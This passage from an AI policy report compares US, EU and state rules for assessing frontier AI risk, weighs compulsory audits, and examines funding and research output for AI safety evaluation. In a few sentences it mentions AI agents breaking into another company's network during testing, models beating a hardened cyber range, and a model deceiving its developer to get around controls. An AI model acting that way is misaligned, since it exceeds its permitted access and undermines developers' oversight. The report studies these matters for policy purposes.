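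SB 53 also covers models a company uses only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But no agency routinely repeats the tests, and a company that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that it used none. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required an independent audit every year.

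Two other Californian bills dealt with auditors. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and developers that obtained it would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. Developers would have an incentive to choose the most lenient certifier, and the main safeguard would be the attorney general's power to revoke a body's designation. AB 1405, as introduced the same year, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give the public a way to report misconduct. Neither bill, as introduced, would require a frontier developer to have an audit.

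New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments negotiated by the governor, it closely follows SB 53 and uses the same computing and revenue thresholds. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which has experience examining companies because it supervises banks and insurers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

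| Rules | Who must assess | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | Nobody; developers may submit models for cyber tests | NSA and other agencies, in secret | None |
| White House accord | Signatories, by promise | An auditor that the company chooses | None |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | AI Office, which can run its own tests | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
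| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Emergency services office receives reports; attorney general enforces | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | New office in the financial regulator; attorney general enforces | $1 million, then $3 million |

### What one developer would owe

A hypothetical American developer has revenue of $800 million in 2026 and $1.2 billion in 2027. It trains Model C with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which exceeds both thresholds, and releases it in the United States and the EU on 1 March 2027. It releases a stronger successor a year later. The company has signed the EU code and follows California's default schedule for reports on internal use.

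| | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, under the code | Risk assessment and report on Model C before 1 March; updated report by 1 September | Yearly review of the framework by 1 March; assessment and report on the successor before release; updated report by 1 September |
| California | Yearly review of the framework; published risk summaries for Model C; four reports on internal use | Yearly review of the framework; published risk summaries for the successor; four reports on internal use |
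| New York | Published framework; published risk summaries for Model C | Updated framework; published risk summaries for the successor |
| Federal government | Nothing compulsory | Nothing compulsory |

The calendar leaves out Illinois, where SB 315 imposes separate duties. Much of the work overlaps, so the company could assess Model C once and adapt the results for each authority. But among the rules in the table, only the EU code, which the company chose to sign, commits it to using outside evaluators. If the company broke the AI Act, it could be fined up to $36 million, based on its 2027 revenue. A single violation in California would cost at most $1 million, or less than 0.1% of that revenue. Bad publicity or a lawsuit would probably deter a company of this size more than California's fine.

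The rules also differ on incident reporting. Suppose Model C breaks into another company's network during a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, and nobody is hurt. The EU code calls for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. California allows 15 days for a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people face imminent death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours. But California's definition mostly requires death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The break-in might count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, and lawyers could dispute that well past the 15-day deadline.

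Federal law could change this schedule. A draft of the Great American AI Act would override some state rules, and Transformer reports that most Democrats found that provision too broad. The draft would also require frontier developers to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI, although they would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

### Whether audits should be compulsory

The best argument for compulsory audits is that a law could give auditors a right to records and interviews that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI allowed it to, and OpenAI's agreement with Apollo limits which employees Apollo can talk to. The Associated Press notes that the companies can restrict outside evaluators' access and do without their work. A law would also apply to developers that have never invited outside evaluators.

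Common rules on access, computing budgets and safeguards would also make companies' results easier to compare. Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators different rights, and a reader can't easily tell whether one company's results are better because its models are safer or because its evaluators saw less. Binding every competitor to the same rules also reduces the commercial disadvantage of being careful, which Anthropic gave as a reason for weakening its promise to pause.

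Auditing methods may not be ready to be required by law. Casper and Mindermann call AI auditing immature, and tests become outdated quickly. If a law passed in January 2026 had required METR's time-horizon suite, auditors would have been using a saturated test by May. A certificate based on such a test could be worse than no certificate, because customers and officials might trust it. Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring state-of-the-art methods, as the EU did, instead of naming particular tests, but then auditors and companies will disagree about which methods qualify.

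Cost is a weaker objection for the companies these laws cover. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, about 0.25% of the imagined developer's 2026 revenue. Small companies would find such a cost much harder to bear, but California's and New York's revenue thresholds exempt them from the main duties. The shortage of qualified people is a more serious objection. If every large developer needed a full audit each year, the few capable organisations would have to hire quickly, do shallower work or turn some clients away. Developers might also hire away the auditors' best staff.

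An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, and making the audit compulsory increases the money at stake. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. The reports became more truthful, and the plants reduced their pollution.

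Random assignment would be harder to arrange in AI, because so few organisations could take part. Rechecking would also be harder, because a second evaluator may reasonably disagree with the first about whether a model is hiding its abilities, whereas a second inspector can measure the same chimney. Moving the work to a government body avoids dependence on the company's money but exposes the work to political pressure, as CAISI's experience in 2026 shows.

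These difficulties apply much more to judging whether a model is safe enough than to establishing what a company did. An auditor can check whether monitoring covered every internal use, whether the tests used the computing budget the company reported, and whether staff ignored a warning. The two evaluators in OpenAI's summer pilot found several gaps of this kind. Compulsory audits of such facts would be feasible now. They would work best alongside minimum standards for what a developer's framework must contain, because a company can easily pass an audit against its own vague promises.

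## Funding and research attention compared with public debate

People who follow AI policy often claim that public debate about the risks has grown faster than the technical work of assessing them. That claim combines funding for assessment, the volume of research, and the attention of voters and politicians, which have all grown at different rates. Frequent audits required by law would take more evaluators than exist now, and money to pay them.

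### Government budgets

CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, according to Transformer. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest is half of a $10 million loan that CAISI is spreading over two years. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, give an official figure of $11.0 million for the fiscal year, which probably leaves out the loan.

Congress set an upper limit on CAISI's funding but did not guarantee a minimum. Federal Budget IQ, which follows federal spending, quotes Congress's instruction that NIST spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million is for CAISI. Members of Congress cited the same sums in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which asked the appropriations committees to prioritise NIST. NIST's total appropriation was $1.85 billion, so CAISI's share was at most about half of one percent.

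For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $28.0 million for CAISI, two and a half times as much. It also proposed cutting the laboratory programmes of NIST, which houses the centre, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Some of the new money would go to aims other than risk assessment. Gates and Szakal list the global adoption of American AI and the study of leading Chinese models alongside tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats.

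Britain spends several times as much. DSIT, the department that ran AISI at the time, allocated it £66 million for 2025-26. The government's June 2025 spending plan gave AISI £240 million out of £2 billion for AI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reports that the £2 billion covers the four years from 2026-27 to 2029-30. That works out at £60 million a year for AISI, slightly less than in 2025-26.

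The plan changed after the incidents of summer 2026. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI. If the Treasury spread this evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI would have about £100 million a year.

Transformer reports that Britain's AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, while the Associated Press' *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's. The ratios differ mostly because Transformer uses a CAISI budget of $15 million and the Associated Press uses $10 million. Both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

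AISI spends money on outside research as well as its own tests, and counts more than £15 million in grants as part of its work. DSIT (2026) credits AISI with testing more than 30 advanced models, while CAISI counts evaluations, so the two totals can't be used to compare the institutes' value for money.

### METR and the philanthropic funders

METR is much smaller than AISI. Its tax filing for 2024, available through ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, lists revenue of $13.6 million and expenses of $8.2 million. Contributions made up 99.7% of the revenue, and about half the spending went on pay. METR ended the year with net assets of $5.4 million, enough for about eight months at that rate of spending. The filing predates METR's work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, so METR's current budget may be quite different.

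METR names a fairly wide group of supporters. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED, and it has since received money from foundations including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts. AISI also funds it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR refuses donations from frontier AI companies and their employees.

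Academic research on AI safety has relied more heavily on Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, than on any other philanthropic funder. Of about 2,300 safety papers from leading conferences, 120 credit it in their acknowledgements, while ten credit the Long-Term Future Fund and eight credit the Future of Life Institute, the next most frequently credited philanthropic funders. Coefficient Giving's annual spending on technical safety peaked at $81.7 million in 2021, roughly what AISI now receives in a year.

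### Safety papers at machine-learning conferences

The most comprehensive figures on research output come from a 2026 count of all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 onwards. The count excludes NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
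| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, two conferences | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The share rose about 25-fold in seven years. It grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, when it nearly tripled, and has since grown by 37% to 46% a year. The missing conference probably doesn't distort the 2026 share much, because the three conferences have had similar shares.

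Very little of this research measures what dangerous things a model can do. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 55 concern dangerous-capability evaluation, which is 2.4% of the safety papers and 0.1% of all papers. Only three have biological risk as their main subject. Interpretability accounts for 657 papers and alignment training for 457.

The count of 55 papers leaves out other research that supports risk assessment. Adding the papers on red-teaming (286), monitoring (53), and scheming and deception (34) brings the total to 428, which is 18% of the safety papers but still only 0.8% of all papers.

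A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety (risks from advanced or misaligned systems); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields, so a paper on a dangerous biological capability could appear under evaluation or biological risk, but not both.

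Small classification errors matter because safety papers are rare. If the classifier wrongly labelled 1% of the other papers as safety, that would add about 535 false entries, nearly a quarter of the total. A steady error of this kind would inflate the early years most and make the growth look slower than it was. Growth would look faster than it was if more authors now mention safety in their abstracts to describe work they would have done anyway, because the classifier would count the new wording as new research.

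The count also omits workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much of risk assessment appears. AISI published its cyber range results on its website, as METR did with its company assessments. Conference papers are therefore a better measure of academic interest in safety than of how much testing is done.

### What the laboratories publish

Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* is a similar study of three developers' own publications. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, from different periods up to 2025. A language model used only the titles to estimate the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then fitted a trend for each company.

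The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic. The decline at Anthropic surprised Finke, because the company has the strongest reputation for safety. But a commenter pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment blog, which the study had missed. Finke had also suggested that Anthropic's product teams may have become more vocal.

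The comparison between companies has two other problems. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to language models, which lowers its safety share. All three companies also keep most of their work on improving frontier models secret, so their publications probably overstate the share of their research that is on safety. Finke acknowledges that the measure may not reflect how the companies divide their staff and computing power, which is what people want to know. Finding that out would require the companies' internal records.

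### Why spending ratios disagree

Public and charitable budgets for assessment are far smaller than the companies' resources. A developer with revenue of $500 million, the threshold for California's main duties, takes in 60 times what METR spent in 2024. OpenAI reportedly considered paying $5 billion or more for Goodfire, over 300 times CAISI's funds for 2026.

People often express the imbalance as a ratio of safety spending to capability spending, but published ratios can differ by orders of magnitude depending on what they count. A hypothetical company spends $20 billion a year on AI, of which $2 billion goes to research and the rest to data centres and running its models. It pays outside evaluators $4 million. All its risk assessment, including the work of those evaluators, costs $40 million, and its safety research in the broadest sense costs $400 million.

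| Safety spending counted | Compared with research | Compared with all AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators, $4 million | 1 to 500 | 1 to 5,000 |
| All risk assessment, $40 million | 1 to 50 | 1 to 500 |
| All safety research, $400 million | 1 to 5 | 1 to 50 |

The company spends 5,000 times as much on AI as on outside evaluation but puts a fifth of its research budget into safety, so a critic and its press office could truthfully describe its spending in very different ways.

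The largest disagreements over what counts as safety spending are about work that makes a model both safer and more useful. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. It began partly as safety research and is now a standard way to make commercial chatbots helpful. Counting all of it would make companies appear to spend a lot on safety, but excluding it would leave out a method that does reduce some harmful behaviour.

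Charitable spending is also hard to classify. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety jumped to $43.2 million in 2017, but $30 million of that was a single grant for OpenAI's general support. Counting that grant as capability spending rather than safety spending can reverse the ratio for the year. Investors have also put about $268 million into AI safety start-ups. They expect a return, so it is debatable whether this money belongs in the same total as donations to METR.

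A spending ratio is useful only if it comes with the year, the organisations covered, and an explanation of how computing costs and research with two purposes were counted. For risk assessment, the most relevant comparison is probably between the cost of developing and running a particular model and the cost of testing it, but companies rarely publish either.

### Voters and Congress

In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters in the 2026 US midterm elections said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

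The question covers more than the risks that assessors study. A voter who objects to a data centre near their home would give the same answer as one who fears that AI agents will escape human control. The poll also included only people who voted, and it is a single measurement. Measuring growth would require asking comparable groups the same question in several years. Counts of news articles also need careful interpretation, because coverage of AI rises when companies release products or their share prices move.

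Congress has also given the issue more attention. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In August, lawmakers began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its assessments.

After the November elections, politicians argued about who should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat expected to become speaker of the House, had declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee chairs then lobbied against one to protect their own areas of responsibility. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI, lost the Democratic leadership contest to Chuck Schumer, who has not said whether he supports one.

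This attention has so far produced little money for testing. Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million for CAISI, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Transformer reports that some lawmakers wanted an amount closer to the $100 million in the draft Great American AI Act, but that a House rule stopped them from exceeding a limit set by the Appropriations Committee.

### Whether debate has outrun assessment

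Conference papers and votes are counted in different units, so comparing their levels can't settle the question. Comparing growth rates avoids this problem but favours whatever started smallest. Safety's share of conference papers could grow 25-fold because it began at 0.3%. If one in ten voters had already cared about AI in 2019, that share could have grown at most tenfold since.

The research figures make the broadest version of the claim doubtful. The number of safety papers rose from 101 in 2023 to 744 in 2025, so academic researchers have not ignored the subject, and voters' interest is unlikely to have grown much faster.

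Funding has grown much more slowly than the number of safety papers. The grants listed in one dataset of the field averaged about $121 million a year in 2022 and 2023, and $134 million a year from 2024 to mid-2026, an increase of 11%. These totals exclude companies' own research, and a few large government commitments can change them substantially. The slow growth is still consistent with the conference count, in which five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to an organisation or funder that specialises in safety, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the growth in papers has come from researchers without such links, whose salaries these grants mostly don't pay.

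The claim is strongest for the American government's published testing. CAISI halted publication just as Congress and voters were taking more interest. The amount of assessment may not have fallen, but the public had less evidence available. The claim fits Britain less well, because AISI kept publishing and received more money within months of the summer's incidents.

A growing field can also fall behind the systems it studies, as happened when two models beat AISI's hardened cyber range. More papers and larger budgets help only if assessors can produce new tests faster than the old ones become too easy for models.

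### Whether money is what the work lacks

Some people in the field think that shortages of skilled staff and access to models limit assessment more than a shortage of money does. The METR author who wrote about the biology trial thought staff were harder to find than funding. METR spent only 60% of its revenue in 2024, which is consistent with this view, but a young charity may also hold money back as a reserve or receive a grant that has to last several years.

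CAISI's troubles in 2026 support the view more strongly. A larger budget would not have kept its first director of the year in post or allowed it to publish. Transformer argues that even AISI's level of funding might not give the centre the authority to do its job. Similarly, even a well-funded evaluator can't inspect records that a developer refuses to show.

But a limited budget also makes it harder to keep staff. Private companies pay more than AISI can, so a higher budget would let it keep some of the staff it now loses. Some work is also expensive. Repeating the $1.9 million biology trial every six months would take a quarter of CAISI's funds for 2026, though only a small part of AISI's.

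How quickly the field can use new money depends on what the money is spent on. Computing power and laboratory time are available almost at once, but evaluators take years to train. If every institute doubled its budget in the same year, the institutes would mostly hire from one another and from the companies they test. The count of fifty-five papers over eight years suggests that few university groups are training specialists in dangerous-capability evaluation. Research grants for such groups would probably add more specialists than higher salaries would, but would take longer to do so.

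### Dependence on a few funders

A funder can influence research without interfering with the results, by choosing which questions get studied. Donors who worry most about catastrophe are likely to support research on loss of control and biological weapons, and they may prefer applicants who share their concerns. Those applicants may then produce the evidence that persuades the donors to keep funding the research. This is a reason to have some of the findings checked by people with different funding and expectations, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

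Coefficient Giving also influences how the public hears about the field, as the primary funder of Transformer, whose article on CAISI argues that the centre needs more money and authority. Transformer discloses the funding in the article. The funding is less of a concern for the article's budget figures, which broadly agree with NIST's, than for its judgement that CAISI has been sidelined.

Relying on one funder is also financially risky. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, gave an estimated $32 million to AI safety within about six months. The exchange collapsed that November, the grants stopped, and some recipients faced demands to return money. An evaluator that lost its funding this way might have to abandon a long assessment or accept paid work from an AI developer.

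Government money reduces dependence on philanthropy but brings political pressure. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the Trump administration planned in October to move three senior officials from the American AI testing centre into the White House. A White House official said the plan was due to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. The move would also put these officials closer to politicians who have promoted rapid AI development.

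AI companies can make other organisations dependent on them by giving computing credits instead of money. The credits that OpenAI gave METR for the Hugging Face investigation were worth about $400,000, equal to 5% of METR's spending in 2024. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, is to receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab isn't set up to judge those companies' models, but if it needed to criticise the companies, it would find their support hard to replace.

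Conflicts of interest can also arise between assessors. AISI, one of METR's funders, arranged for METR to review the July incident in AISI's own cyber tests. METR says it discloses any conflict it can't remove. To judge how serious this conflict is, readers would need to know how much AISI gives METR and whether METR could easily do without the money.
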